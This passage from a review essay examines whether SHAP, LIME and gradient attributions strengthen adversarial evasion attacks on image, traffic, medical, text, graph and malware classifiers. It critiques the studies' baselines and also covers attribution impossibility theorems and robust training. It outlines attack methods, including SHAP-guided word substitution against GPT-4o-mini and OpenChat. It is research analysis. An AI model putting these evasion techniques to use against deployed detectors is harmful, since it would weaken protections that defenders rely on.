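| Cats and dogs | 98% | 89% |
| MNIST digits | 34% | 60% |
| Women's and men's faces | 69% | 98% |

The SHAP attack did better than FGSM on three of the four collections, by 21 to 29 points, and worse on the other by 9. But FGSM is a weak baseline, and Mollard and colleagues note that it favours speed and often fails. Their SHAP attack needs full access to the model and a lot of computation. An attacker with those resources could run C&W, which reached 99% in Amich and Eshete's tests without using any explanation.

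Mollard and colleagues also didn't set a common numerical limit on how much the two attacks could change an image. They adjusted both until the changes looked barely noticeable. With their recommended settings, the SHAP attack changes each pixel it selects by at least a tenth of the brightness range and leaves the others alone. FGSM spreads its changes over the whole image, and its setting was a fifth of the range on three of the four collections. Whether these changes are equally visible is a matter of judgement, and a slightly different judgement could change the size of SHAP's lead.

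They suggest that SHAP has an advantage when a model's gradients are uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. An attack that relies on gradients would then have little useful information, which would be a good reason to use an explanation. But a black-box attack doesn't need gradients, so comparing SHAP with one would show whether the explanation was the best way around the problem.

It's also unclear what information from SHAP the attack uses. In the description, pixels that support the correct class move towards a neutral brightness and pixels that oppose it move towards black or white, but in the printed formula, every selected pixel moves away from the extremes, whatever the sign of its score. If the code follows the formula, the attack mostly fades very bright and very dark pixels that SHAP rated as important, and the obvious control would be to fade the same number of bright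 and dark pixels chosen at random.

*XSub*, by contrast, uses very few queries but makes large changes to the image. It replaces the image's highest-scoring pixels with the highest-scoring pixels from an image of another class. Each attacked image needs a fixed number of queries, and the attacker can prepare the replacement pixels in advance. However, each explanation is counted as a single query, which is reasonable if the model's owner provides explanations but misleading if the attacker has to compute them.

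Swapping one pixel fooled the CIFAR-10 network only 10.3% of the time. The attack subtracts the old pixel's value and adds the new one, and success rose to 79.6% when the attacker first multiplied only the old value by 100. This can produce a pixel far brighter or darker than any in a real image, and the published formula doesn't bring it back into range, so the increase came more from the size of the change than from SHAP's choice of pixel. Stronger changes were also easier to detect. With the old pixel's multiplier at 1, raising the new pixel's multiplier from 10 to 100 increased the share of altered images that a defence called Beatrix detected from 8.7% to 49.3%.

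With 90 swapped pixels and much less amplification, success reached 96.0%. But 90 pixels are 9% of a CIFAR-10 image, and the changes start to become visible at about 30 pixels. *XSub* compares its attack only with EG-Booster, which had a success rate of 28.87%. That rate comes from the boosted HopSkipJump attack on a different network, where no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that can push a pixel far outside the normal range ought to do better. A more useful test would make the same amplified change to a randomly chosen pixel, to show how much SHAP's choice of pixel matters.

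EG-Booster and XSub both treat SHAP as a black-box tool, but they use DeepExplainer, a version that works backwards through the layers of a neural network. An attacker who can run DeepExplainer can usually compute gradients too, and should then be compared with white-box attacks. The black-box description fits only if somebody else supplies the explanation. The earlier ResNet-50 experiment fits that case better because its attacker received explanations from outside. That attacker needed about a tenth of the queries and also beat an ordinary attack that had five substitute models.

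### Network traffic and other tabular data

Tabular models usually have far fewer inputs than image models, so an attacker without an explanation can realistically try features one by one. This makes it easier to work out how much an explanation adds to an attack.

Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, in *When Explanations Help Attackers*, tested a neural network that looks for malicious traffic. Its 60 inputs are six properties of each of the first ten packets in a connection. They ranked the inputs by median SHAP score across 100 malicious connections, then used that ranking to attack 100 different connections. Changing only the top-ranked input got 94% of them past the detector, compared with 54% when they tried up to three random inputs per connection, one at a time.

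The ranking contains useful information, and it carried over to connections that SHAP hadn't explained. But the random attacker did badly mainly because it had only three tries. Of the 60 inputs, 18 worked at least some of the time in the random test, and many of those worked every time. A single random choice from the 60 succeeds about 24% of the time on average. At least one of three independent tries would then succeed about 57% of the time, close to the measured 54%, and at least one of ten would succeed about 94% of the time.

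So on this detector, an attacker without SHAP's ranking would need roughly nine extra tries per connection. This is only an estimate, because the random test averaged at most five attempts per input, and failures on the same connection may not be independent. Nine tries could still matter to an attacker who risks detection with each one, and each try can take many queries because the attacker has to search for a value that works.

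An attacker may also be able to find the same input more simply, by comparing examples of benign and malicious traffic. In benign traffic, the top-ranked input mostly took one default value, which never appeared in the malicious samples. The attacker could notice this without querying the detector or explaining it. Copying that value wasn't enough to fool the detector, so the attacker would still have had to search for a value that worked. A good control would rank inputs by how well they separate benign from malicious traffic. If that ranking did as well as SHAP, the weakness would come from a quirk of the dataset that the explanation merely revealed.

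*Minimal but Lethal*, by Siqueira, Lui and colleagues, compares an explanation-guided attack with an ordinary one. Both attacks targeted a tree-based model that detects attacks on a medical monitoring system from 39 measurements of network traffic and patients' vital signs. The researchers assumed that an insider had leaked the model and its training data. The explanation-guided attack used SHAP to pick one feature and shifted it in every malicious record. The ordinary attack was HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's predicted labels.

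| Type of malicious record | SHAP, one feature changed | HopSkipJump, many features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered data | 100% | 100% |
| Spoofing | 93% | 100% |

The explanation did not improve the attack's success rate. Siqueira and colleagues argue that the SHAP attack is stealthier because it changes only one feature. But it shifts that feature by about a third of its standard deviation for altered data and nine-tenths for spoofing, while HopSkipJump appears to shift each feature by around a hundredth or less. A defender who looks for unusual values might find HopSkipJump's changes harder to notice.

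The one-feature attack is still probably more realistic. HopSkipJump also changed network addresses and patients' vital signs, which an attacker may be unable to control, and a tiny numerical shift to an address doesn't produce another valid address. But if the attacker can change only one feature, SHAP should be compared with testing all 39 features one at a time and keeping the best, rather than with HopSkipJump. An attacker with full access to the model could run those tests, so SHAP at most saves the attacker that work.

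SHAP's ranking was also less reliable than it looks from the success rates. For altered data, changing one of its top three features had no effect on detection, however large the change. Siqueira and colleagues had to test the three separately to learn which ones worked. They based the rankings on malicious records that the model had missed, and the test set had only two of those for altered data. An average over two records may not represent the other 194.

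The 93% for spoofing also needs adjusting. The model missed 66 of the 240 spoofing records before anyone changed them. If those stayed undetected, a 93% evasion rate means the attack hid about 158 of the other 174, or 91%. The table of predictions for this attack shows a lower total, 205 of 240, which matches the reported detection score for a smaller shift. These differences don't change the conclusion much, since HopSkipJump got all 240 past the model.

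HopSkipJump's success rate varied widely with the set-up across these studies. It succeeded every time on the medical records but only 14.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 in Amich and Eshete's tests. An explanation-guided attack with a 60% success rate would therefore look much better than HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 but much worse on the medical records.

Okada and colleagues (2025), whose method inspired the medical study, reported that their attack evaded several intrusion detectors 95.7% to 100% of the time without access to the models' internals. According to Siqueira and colleagues' review, Okada's team didn't compare it with an ordinary attack, so an attack without explanations might have evaded the detectors as often.

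The same review describes MEAttack, an image attack by Yan and colleagues (2024) that was compared with AutoZOOM, an attack that uses no explanations. MEAttack needed between 2.6 and 4.2 times fewer queries and had higher success rates. The largest gain was on MNIST, where its success rate was 20.8 times as high with a tenth of the queries. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, AutoZOOM must have succeeded less than 5% of the time in that test, and beating an attack that fails so often is weak evidence that the explanation caused the improvement.

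*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) combines SHAP with a search that uses only the model's output labels, and reports success rates consistently above 90% on tabular models ranging from decision trees to language models. The search is more likely to change features with high SHAP scores. It makes larger changes until the label flips, then narrows in on the point where it flips. A search like this can often succeed whichever features it tries first, so the high success rate doesn't show how much SHAP contributed. Measuring that would require running the same search with every feature equally likely to be changed.

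Kazoom and colleagues measure distance in a way that makes the size of the changes hard to judge. They multiply each squared change by the size of the feature's SHAP score, so a large change to a feature with a score near zero adds almost nothing to the distance. They intend this to discourage large edits to influential features, even though their search preferentially edits those features. An altered record could be very close to the original by this measure and look quite different to a person reading it.

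A ranking adds little when there are very few features. In Sánchez Collado's substation experiment, changing the two top-ranked features of denial-of-service traffic cut detection from 94.8% to zero for the linear classifier and to 1.0% for the random forest. But six features form only 15 pairs, so an attacker without a ranking could try them all. The 60 inputs in Mangiacapre and colleagues' detector form 1,770 pairs, and the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image form about 4.7 million. An explanation should save the most work when there are many features, only a few of them are useful, and the attacker has to change several at once.

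### Text

On text, the natural baseline is stronger because TextFooler already ranks words by importance. Comparing it with SHAP therefore shows how much SHAP adds over an attribution that takes less compute, not over no information about the words.

Gniewkowski and colleagues made this comparison in 2023. Their SHAP-guided attack outperformed two standard attacks, TextFooler on three of five datasets and TextBugger on four. The largest gain was on a set of Polish Wikipedia articles, where they reported beating TextFooler by over 3,100% and TextBugger by over 420%.

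Those percentages are easier to interpret alongside the underlying success rates. Gniewkowski and colleagues repeat their 2023 results for BERT in their later study of language models. On the Polish articles, the SHAP-guided attack fooled BERT 10.89% of the time by deleting letters from important words and 1.68% of the time by swapping in synonyms. If the 3,100% refers to the letter-deletion attack, TextFooler must have succeeded about 0.3% of the time, or on roughly one of the 358 test articles. The ratio would then be large mainly because TextFooler rarely succeeded, rather than because the SHAP-guided attack was very effective.

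The later study extends the attack to two large language models, OpenChat and GPT-4o-mini, but includes no attack without explanations. The success rates for causing any wrong answer were:

| Texts | Change | BERT | OpenChat | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | Synonyms | 2.27% | 7.44% | 7.65% |
| English news | Deleted letters | 2.99% | 7.85% | 7.69% |
| Polish Wikipedia | Synonyms | 1.68% | 0.00% | 0.28% |
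| Polish Wikipedia | Deleted letters | 10.89% | 0.28% | 0.84% |

For GPT-4o-mini on the Polish articles, 0.28% is one article and 0.84% is three. Both language models classified these articles with 99% accuracy before the attack, compared with 85% for the English news. The Polish articles are also longer, averaging 186 words to the English articles' 38, so changing a few words leaves more of the evidence intact.

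With success rates this low, even a comparison with randomly chosen words would be useful. A language model that misclassifies 15% of news stories is probably near a decision boundary on many others, and harmless rewording might flip several percent of its answers. If replacing random words with synonyms flipped 6% of them, SHAP would account for less than two points of the 7.65%, but if it flipped only 1%, SHAP would account for most of it.

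Gniewkowski and colleagues conclude that a brute-force search can generate up to 500 times more candidate texts, and that SHAP achieves similar success with far fewer queries. They give no success rate for brute force, so the claim about similar success is hard to assess. The saving in queries is plausible, because they computed a single ranking from 100 news stories and reused it for all 6,840 in the test set. Reusing a ranking avoids much of the work that makes SHAP unattractive when an attacker has to explain every text separately.

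The low rates may also reflect the use of a shared ranking, since words that matter on average may not matter in a particular story. Synonyms fooled GPT-4o-mini on 11% of the 100 stories used to build the ranking, compared with 7.65% of new stories. That difference could be due to chance, but Gniewkowski and colleagues expect that explaining each text separately would help the attack slightly.

Steering a text towards one chosen class was harder. For this they ranked words by the difference between two SHAP scores:

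$$\Delta S(w) = S_A(w) - S_B(w),$$

where $S_A(w)$ is how much word $w$ supports the current class and $S_B(w)$ is how much it supports the class the attacker wants. A word at the top of this ranking supports the current class without also supporting the wanted one, so changing it should push the text in the right direction. They compared this with the ordinary ranking, which uses only $S_A$, and counted how often each attack reached the chosen class.

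The new ranking made attacks on BERT much more successful. For attacks that delete letters, it raised the success rate from 0.74% to 7.41% on the Polish articles and from 1.25% to 2.98% on English news. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the success rate of synonym attacks on English news only from 2.52% to 3.04%, and all of the gain came from one of the three chosen classes. Neither ranking moved any Polish article into the chosen class on that model.

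Both attacks used SHAP scores, so this comparison doesn't show what an attacker could do without an explanation. The attack on BERT improved because the attacker combined the scores in a way that suited the goal. An attacker can therefore gain more from SHAP without a more accurate explainer.

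## When do accurate attributions fail to help an attacker?

An accurate attribution is of little use to an attacker if it describes a different change from the one they can make. SHAP measures the effect of replacing features with baseline values, so its scores can be exactly right and still give the wrong direction for a small change. They can also fail to show that two features carry the same information, in which case the attacker has to change both. An attacker with the model's gradient may not need an attribution at all, and one who has to alter a real object, such as a computer program, may be unable to change the features that matter most. These limits matter less than they seem to, mainly because an attacker can test a guess on the model and doesn't have to succeed every time.

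### Small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP can be useless for predicting the effect of a small change to the input. The theorem covers every explainer that is both complete (its scores sum to the prediction minus the average baseline output) and linear. An explainer is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, while LIME and the plain gradient don't.

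Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature moves a little way from its current value. The user applies some rule to the attribution and picks an answer. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models where the first answer is true, and sensitivity its lowest chance where the second is true. The theorem states that for every possible rule

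$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no rule has a better guarantee than a coin.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to move in both directions, and some baseline values must lie outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet the second assumption.

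An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Two lenders each use a model that scores applicants only by the age of their bank account. Both models output 0.6 for an account that is 10 years old and 0.4 at the baseline of 2 years, so SHAP gives the feature a score of 0.2 in both. But between 9 and 11 years, the first model's output rises by 0.05 a year and the second's falls by 0.05 a year. Making the account a year younger lowers the first output to 0.55 and raises the second to 0.65. Nobody could tell from the score of 0.2 which will happen.

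Bilodeau and colleagues' proof does this in general. They fix whatever behaviour the user is asking about, then change the model outside the neighbourhood until the average baseline output produces any score they like. Linearity extends the argument to many features. The gradient avoids the problem because it depends only on the model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood. They also proved that, for small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

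This guarantee covers the worst case, and training might seldom produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied an average case, with models of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the SHAP score and the slope disagree in sign at least a quarter of the time. However, their proof assumes an average baseline value of zero, which they don't state as a condition, and the result can fail without it. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline value of 0.87, which meets the stated conditions, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time. SHAP comes closer to measuring the effect of a small change as the baseline moves closer to the input.

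Their experiments used neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three collections of images. They changed each feature's value by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether an explainer had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On some of the tabular tasks, LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did much better than guessing, contrary to what SHAP's reputation would suggest.

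SHAP probably did poorly partly because of how the experimenters read its scores. They took a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This reading would fail for many features even in a linear model, where the score is the slope multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. A feature below its baseline therefore gets a score with the opposite sign to its slope. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this explanation because no value can then be below the baseline. An attacker who knows the baseline could correct for the difference. The theorem covers such attackers, but the experiment didn't test them.

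In Bilodeau and colleagues' tests on images, none of the explainers, including the gradient, did much better than guessing. Yet gradient attacks on images often work, as the EG-Booster experiments showed. The tests changed one pixel at a time, whereas a gradient attack changes thousands of pixels slightly, so an attribution that does badly on the tests could still support a strong attack.

The gradient has a similar weakness once the attacker moves further from the explained input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that a gradient reveals nothing about a model's predictions at other points if the slope can change arbitrarily fast, and that collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help. The gradient becomes informative if the user knows a limit on how steep the model is and how quickly the slope changes. But the paper counts an explanation as informative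 only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty, while an attacker can benefit from a hint that is right 60% of the time.

An attacker who can query the model may also be able to do without the hint. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula for the chance of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$, using $n$ random queries, is

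$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. If the effect may depend on ten features at once, getting above 90% takes an estimated 20,000 queries, roughly. Direct testing can therefore replace an explanation with only a few queries when one feature is enough, but it takes many more when the attacker has to find a combination.

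### Redundant features

SHAP scores can also be ambiguous when features act in combination. Suppose an alarm sounds (output 1) if either of two sensors detects smoke, and both currently do. The baseline is no smoke at either sensor. SHAP adds the sensors' readings one at a time. The first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each sensor comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2. Yet switching off just one sensor doesn't change the output, because the other still triggers the alarm.

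If the alarm sounds only when both sensors detect smoke, the model is $x_1 x_2$ from earlier. Each sensor again scores 1/2, but switching off either one now silences the alarm. The table also lists the scores from the LIME-style regression in the first section.

| Alarm sounds if | SHAP scores | LIME-style scores | Output with one sensor off | Output with both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects smoke | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
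| Both sensors detect smoke | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

SHAP's scores are exact and sum to 1 in both cases, so an attacker can't tell from them whether one change is enough. The LIME-style scores sum to 2/3 in one case and 4/3 in the other. These sums are errors by SHAP's standard, but an attacker can use them to tell the two alarms apart.

Redundancy can also put the wrong feature at the top of the ranking. In the earlier film review, the model gave 1 point if either "superb" or "moving" was present and 0.4 for "classic", and SHAP produced the better attack when the attacker could delete two words. Suppose the model and both sets of attribution scores stay the same, but the threshold is 1.2 and the attacker can delete only one word. SHAP ranks "classic" last, so the attacker deletes "superb" or "moving" and the score stays at 1.4. The LIME-style regression ranks "classic" first, and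 deleting it lowers the score to 1, which flips the prediction.

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), Mothilal, Tan and their colleagues tested how often changing one top-ranked feature is enough to flip a prediction on real data. They took 200 records from each of three datasets about income or credit and searched for altered versions that flipped the prediction, changing only the feature that LIME or SHAP ranked first, second or third. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, the search succeeded less than half the time for each of these features, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three worked almost every time.

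That comparison makes the top features look weaker than they are, because it compares one feature with 17. The researchers also counted how many different altered records the search could find, up to eight for each original, but an attacker needs only one. On a dataset of loans, changing LIME's top feature, usually the lender's grade for the loan, nearly always produced at least one altered record with a different prediction. Higher-ranked features also generally flipped more predictions than lower-ranked ones, so the rankings contained useful information.

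The same study shows that an attacker may have many ways to succeed. On German-Credit and the income data, the search still succeeded nearly every time when the researchers held any one of the top three features fixed. One search method tended to change features that LIME ranked very low. In 98% of the German-Credit records, the two features it changed most often were those LIME ranked 13th and 18th. An attacker can therefore succeed with a ranking that looks quite wrong by LIME's standard.

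A ranking designed for a more specific question can do better than SHAP. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) looks for features that are enough to produce a given prediction. On credit and spam data, these features were more informative than the same number of SHAP's top features. The choice between versions of SHAP seems to matter less. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) found no considerable difference between SHAP-based techniques on any of its measures, including how small a change suggested by the explanation would alter the decision.

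Neighbouring pixels in an image are often redundant. Mollard and colleagues point out that neutralising only the pixels that support a class can leave a gap in the shape of those pixels, which a network may still recognise, so they designed their attack to also strengthen pixels that oppose the class.

Redundancy also worsens the earlier problem of explaining a stand-in for the target. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry the same information, models that are nearly equally good can rank them in opposite orders. Even if SHAP is correct about both models, explaining the stand-in can lead the attacker to a feature that the target hardly uses.

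### Attackers who already have the gradient

A white-box attacker can compute any attribution themselves, so an explanation from the model's owner gives them no new information. For small changes to continuous features, the gradient already gives the best direction, and an attribution can at most match it. This fits the finding that SHAP added almost nothing to the C&W attack on images.

The gradient is less reliable when the attacker can't make small changes. In a graph, such as a set of research papers connected by citations, each link is either present or absent. Suppose a model's output is $\min(1, 2t)$, where $t$ is the strength of one link. The link is present, so $t = 1$, and the slope there is zero. The gradient therefore gives the link a score of 0, but deleting the link cuts the output from 1 to 0. The slope is 2 over the first half of the range from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ and 0 over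 the second half. Integrated Gradients averages these slopes and gives the link a score of 1, which is exactly how much the output falls when the link is deleted.

For this reason, *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) replaces the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients in two standard white-box attacks. This is a good case for the claim that better attributions make better attacks, because Integrated Gradients estimates the effect of the change the attacker will make. The attacker could instead add or delete each link in turn and record the output, but a graph with 3,000 nodes has about 4.5 million possible links, so calculating gradients for all of them together takes far less work.

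The scores can also go out of date during the attack. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) explains that changing one link can alter the gradient for another link that shares a node with it. An attacker who computes the scores once and changes the ten highest-scoring links may therefore do worse than one who recomputes them after every change. A complicated method may not always be necessary, since adding or deleting links at random sometimes works well, according to *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018).

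Attackers who can change only a limited number of features have another reason to use more than the gradient, since the feature with the steepest slope can be the wrong one to change, as in the earlier three-feature example. But white-box attackers have methods designed for such limits. Mollard and colleagues cite one by Papernot and colleagues (2016) that caused errors by changing only about 4% of the input. An explainer would have to beat a method like that to be worth the extra computation.

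Mollard and colleagues' argument about gradient masking has a similar weakness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes masking in models that read marks on ballots. An attack that can change pixels without limit should always succeed, but one multi-step gradient attack still left a network with 16% accuracy. The researchers dealt with this by refining a different gradient attack, without using an explainer. An uninformative gradient may therefore mean only that the attack needs fixing.

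### Features that the attacker can't change

Attribution methods score the entries of a feature vector, but an attacker often has to alter the real object behind it. Let $z$ be the object and $h(z)$ its feature vector. The attacker can only reach vectors in the set

$$R(z) = \{\,h(z') : z' \text{ still serves the purpose of } z\,\}.$$

A SHAP or LIME score doesn't depend on which changes are possible or useful to an attacker. If "repellent" is the most important word in a hostile film review, deleting it may fool the classifier, but it also removes the criticism the reviewer wanted to publish. Even if a loan model relies heavily on age, an applicant can't change their age.

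An accurate explanation of a malware classifier can point to features that an attacker cannot safely change. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) studied classifiers that use 1,549 yes/no features. Each feature records whether a program showed some behaviour when it ran, such as loading a particular library. Removing a behaviour could break the program, so they allowed the attack only to add behaviours.

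If SHAP represents a missing feature by zero, every behaviour absent from the program already equals its baseline value and must score exactly zero. These scores would be correct, but they wouldn't help an attacker who may change only absent behaviours. The attacker would need a different baseline, such as average values from harmless programs, or an explainer that switches absent features on in some of its copies of the program.

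Even a permitted change to the vector may not correspond to any real program. Amich and Eshete also used EMBER, a dataset that describes program files by 2,351 features, including how often each byte value occurs. Those frequencies can't change independently, since raising one lowers others, and editing the file can change its size and other features too. Amich and Eshete changed only the vectors and did not study how to turn them back into working programs. Their success rates therefore measure how easily altered vectors fool the classifiers, and the rates for real files could be lower.

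An attacker can partly get around this by ignoring the features they can't change and using the ranking of the rest. The limit still weakens the link between accuracy and attack strength. For example, SHAP might beat LIME on a fidelity test that covers every feature because it scores age more accurately, but that wouldn't help an attacker who can't change anyone's age.

### How well successful attacks match the explanations

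Amich and Eshete mainly asked whether successful attacks change the features that an explainer would mark as important. They attacked seven malware classifiers by changing features step by step until the prediction flipped, and one handwritten-digit classifier by adding random noise to the background. They then explained each altered input, using LIME for malware and SHAP for digits, and checked the sign of each changed feature's score.

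On average across the eight models, 36% of the changed features still supported the correct class. An altered input was considered highly correlated with its explanation if more than half of its changes counted towards the error, based on an average of the scores for the correct and wrong classes. Only 55% of the altered inputs met this criterion, with rates ranging from 33% for one tree-based model to 97% for a neural network trained on EMBER.

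These figures probably overstate how many changes were mistakes. The explainer scores the altered input, so the sign of a feature's score shows which class the feature supports after the change, not which way the change moved the prediction. If a feature's support for the correct class falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the change helped the attacker, but Amich and Eshete would count it as an error. Undoing each change and querying the model again would be a better test. EG-Booster does something similar, and the changes it undid without any loss of success are better evidence that attacks make unnecessary changes.

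For the digits, 49% of the changed pixels still supported the correct class, which is close to the half expected from random noise.

In a second experiment, they explained each input before attacking it and changed only features that supported the correct class. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Data | Model | Accuracy after plain attack | Accuracy after guided attack | Changes still supporting the correct class, plain | Changes still supporting the correct class, guided |
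|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program behaviour | Neural network | 6.1% | 0% | 33.0% | 14.2% |
| Program behaviour | Logistic regression | 21.8% | 0% | 38.9% | 6.0% |
| Program behaviour | Random forest | 18.6% | 0% | 60.7% | 51.3% |
| Program behaviour | Decision tree | 7.8% | 1.4% | 37.9% | 3.4% |
| Program behaviour | Extra trees | 16.3% | 0% | 54.6% | 1.2% |
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 56.1% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 2.7% |
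| EMBER | Neural network | 12.1% | 11.7% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Digits | Neural network | 33.1% | 24.7% | 49.4% | 43.4% |

Guiding the attack with explanations lowered accuracy on every model, by 13 percentage points on average. This compares the guided attack with a fairly crude one that had no explanation. Like EG-Booster, the guided attack used only the signs of the attribution scores.

The attack's gains don't closely follow how much guidance improves its changes. On extra trees, a relative of the random forest, guidance cut the share of changes that still supported the correct class from 54.6% to 1.2%. On the random forest, the share fell only from 60.7% to 51.3%, yet accuracy dropped to zero on both models. Amich and Eshete suggest that LIME may describe complex models like these poorly because it fits a straight line to them. Either the attack succeeded every time with an inaccurate explainer,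 or LIME was accurate and the attack on the random forest succeeded every time even though about half of its changes still supported the correct class.

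## Can explainability and robustness improve together?

Explainability and robustness can improve together, and with image classifiers they often do. Training a classifier to resist attacks tends to make its explanations look more sensible to people, but there is little evidence that this training makes them more faithful to the model. A model's predictions can also stay steady under attack while its explanations change a lot, or the reverse.

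A developer can change a model, and the new version may be both easier to explain and harder to attack. Whether this happens is a separate question from whether an attacker can use an explanation, because an attacker faces one fixed model and may gain from a better description of it.

### What robust training does to explanations

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model with altered inputs throughout training and teaches it to classify them correctly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the gradients of image classifiers trained with and without this method. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise to a person, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted edges and other visible parts of the object.

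They also described a simple setting that shows why robust training changes which features a model uses. In a version with numbers, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches it 95% of the time. Another 400 weak features each equal 0.2 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but averaging all 400 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.05, so a model that uses the average is right 99.997% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.4 can change the 0.2 in each weak feature to −0.2, which makes that model wrong 99.997% of the time. The same attacker can't flip the strong feature's sign, so a model that relies on it alone is still right 95% of the time.

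Adversarial training pushes the model towards the strong feature. This makes the explanation simpler. If people would recognise the feature, such as the shape of an animal's ears, the explanation also becomes more plausible, meaning that it agrees better with the evidence a person would use. But the explainer hasn't become more accurate, because the gradient describes the model correctly both before and after training.

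Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the effect using the data manifold, the small part of the space of possible images that contains realistic ones. Most small changes to a photograph, such as random speckle, lead off the manifold. If a model hardly responds to those changes, its gradient must point mostly along the manifold, towards other realistic images, and a person can make sense of it. If realistic variation around a CIFAR-10 image covered 50 of its 3,072 dimensions, random noise would put about 98% of its energy into the other 3,022. Training a model to ignore noise would therefore mostly remove the part of the gradient that looks meaningless. A model that is too robust also starts to ignore differences between realistic images, which harms both its accuracy and its gradients.

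Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) studied a different property, the evenness of attributions, in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* They tested five classifiers on two datasets and found that those with attributions spread more evenly over many features were harder to evade. The relationship was strong for Integrated Gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input, but unreliable for the plain gradient.

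This seems to contradict the example with 400 weak features, where the robust model relies on just one, because the two cases involve different kinds of attack. Suppose an app scores 2.5 above the threshold for malware, and ten features, each equal to 1, contribute to its score. Detector A gives each feature a weight of 1. Detector B gives one feature 5.5 and the other nine 0.5 each, so the weights sum to 10 in both. An attacker who removes whole features must remove three to get past A but only one to get past B. An attacker who shrinks every feature by the same amount must shrink them by just over 0.25 in either case. Spreading attributions evenly therefore protects against attacks that change a few features, but not against attacks that change all of them slightly. It also makes an explanation less useful to an attacker, because removing any three features gets past A and a perfect ranking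 of them wouldn't help.

With other kinds of data, robust training may not make explanations more plausible, because robust features don't necessarily match patterns that people can perceive (Cresswell, 2025, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*). The review adds that adversarial training on such data can lower the fidelity of explanations. The evidence for lower fidelity is thin, since the review cites only one study, on convolutional networks for engineering.

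Cresswell finds conflicts in both directions between every pair of five goals (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and measuring uncertainty) and concludes that such conflicts are pervasive. But Cresswell deliberately leaves out cases where two goals help each other, so the review doesn't show that conflicts are more common than mutual benefits, only that they are easy to find.

### Using attributions to train a model

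Developers can also use attributions to make a model more robust. The usual method adds a penalty to the training objective when the model appears to rely on the wrong features.

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, used LIME in this way on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They flagged a feature as spurious if it met any of three conditions:

- LIME gave it a high score, but a larger reference network didn't treat it as important.
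- The model's output was very sensitive to it.
- Its LIME score varied a lot when the image changed slightly.

They then masked the flagged features, penalised the model's sensitivity to them, retrained it with FGSM examples and repeated the process. Accuracy under attack rose substantially:

| Dataset | Attack | Attack strength | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% |
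| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 0.01 | 30.41% | 43.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 0.03 | 11.38% | 24.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.01 | 23.06% | 41.96% |

These gains can't be credited to LIME, because the method includes adversarial training, which would raise robustness on its own. A fair test would compare the method with a network that had the same adversarial training but no LIME. Wang and colleagues also show the improvement in explanations only with example pictures and don't measure fidelity.

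Oddly, both networks did better under attack on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects to the images, the refined network averaged 87.15% under FGSM at strength 0.01, compared with 72.59% on the ordinary images. The original network scored 70.30%, compared with 54.29%. Corruption normally makes images harder to classify, so the two tests probably differed in some other way.

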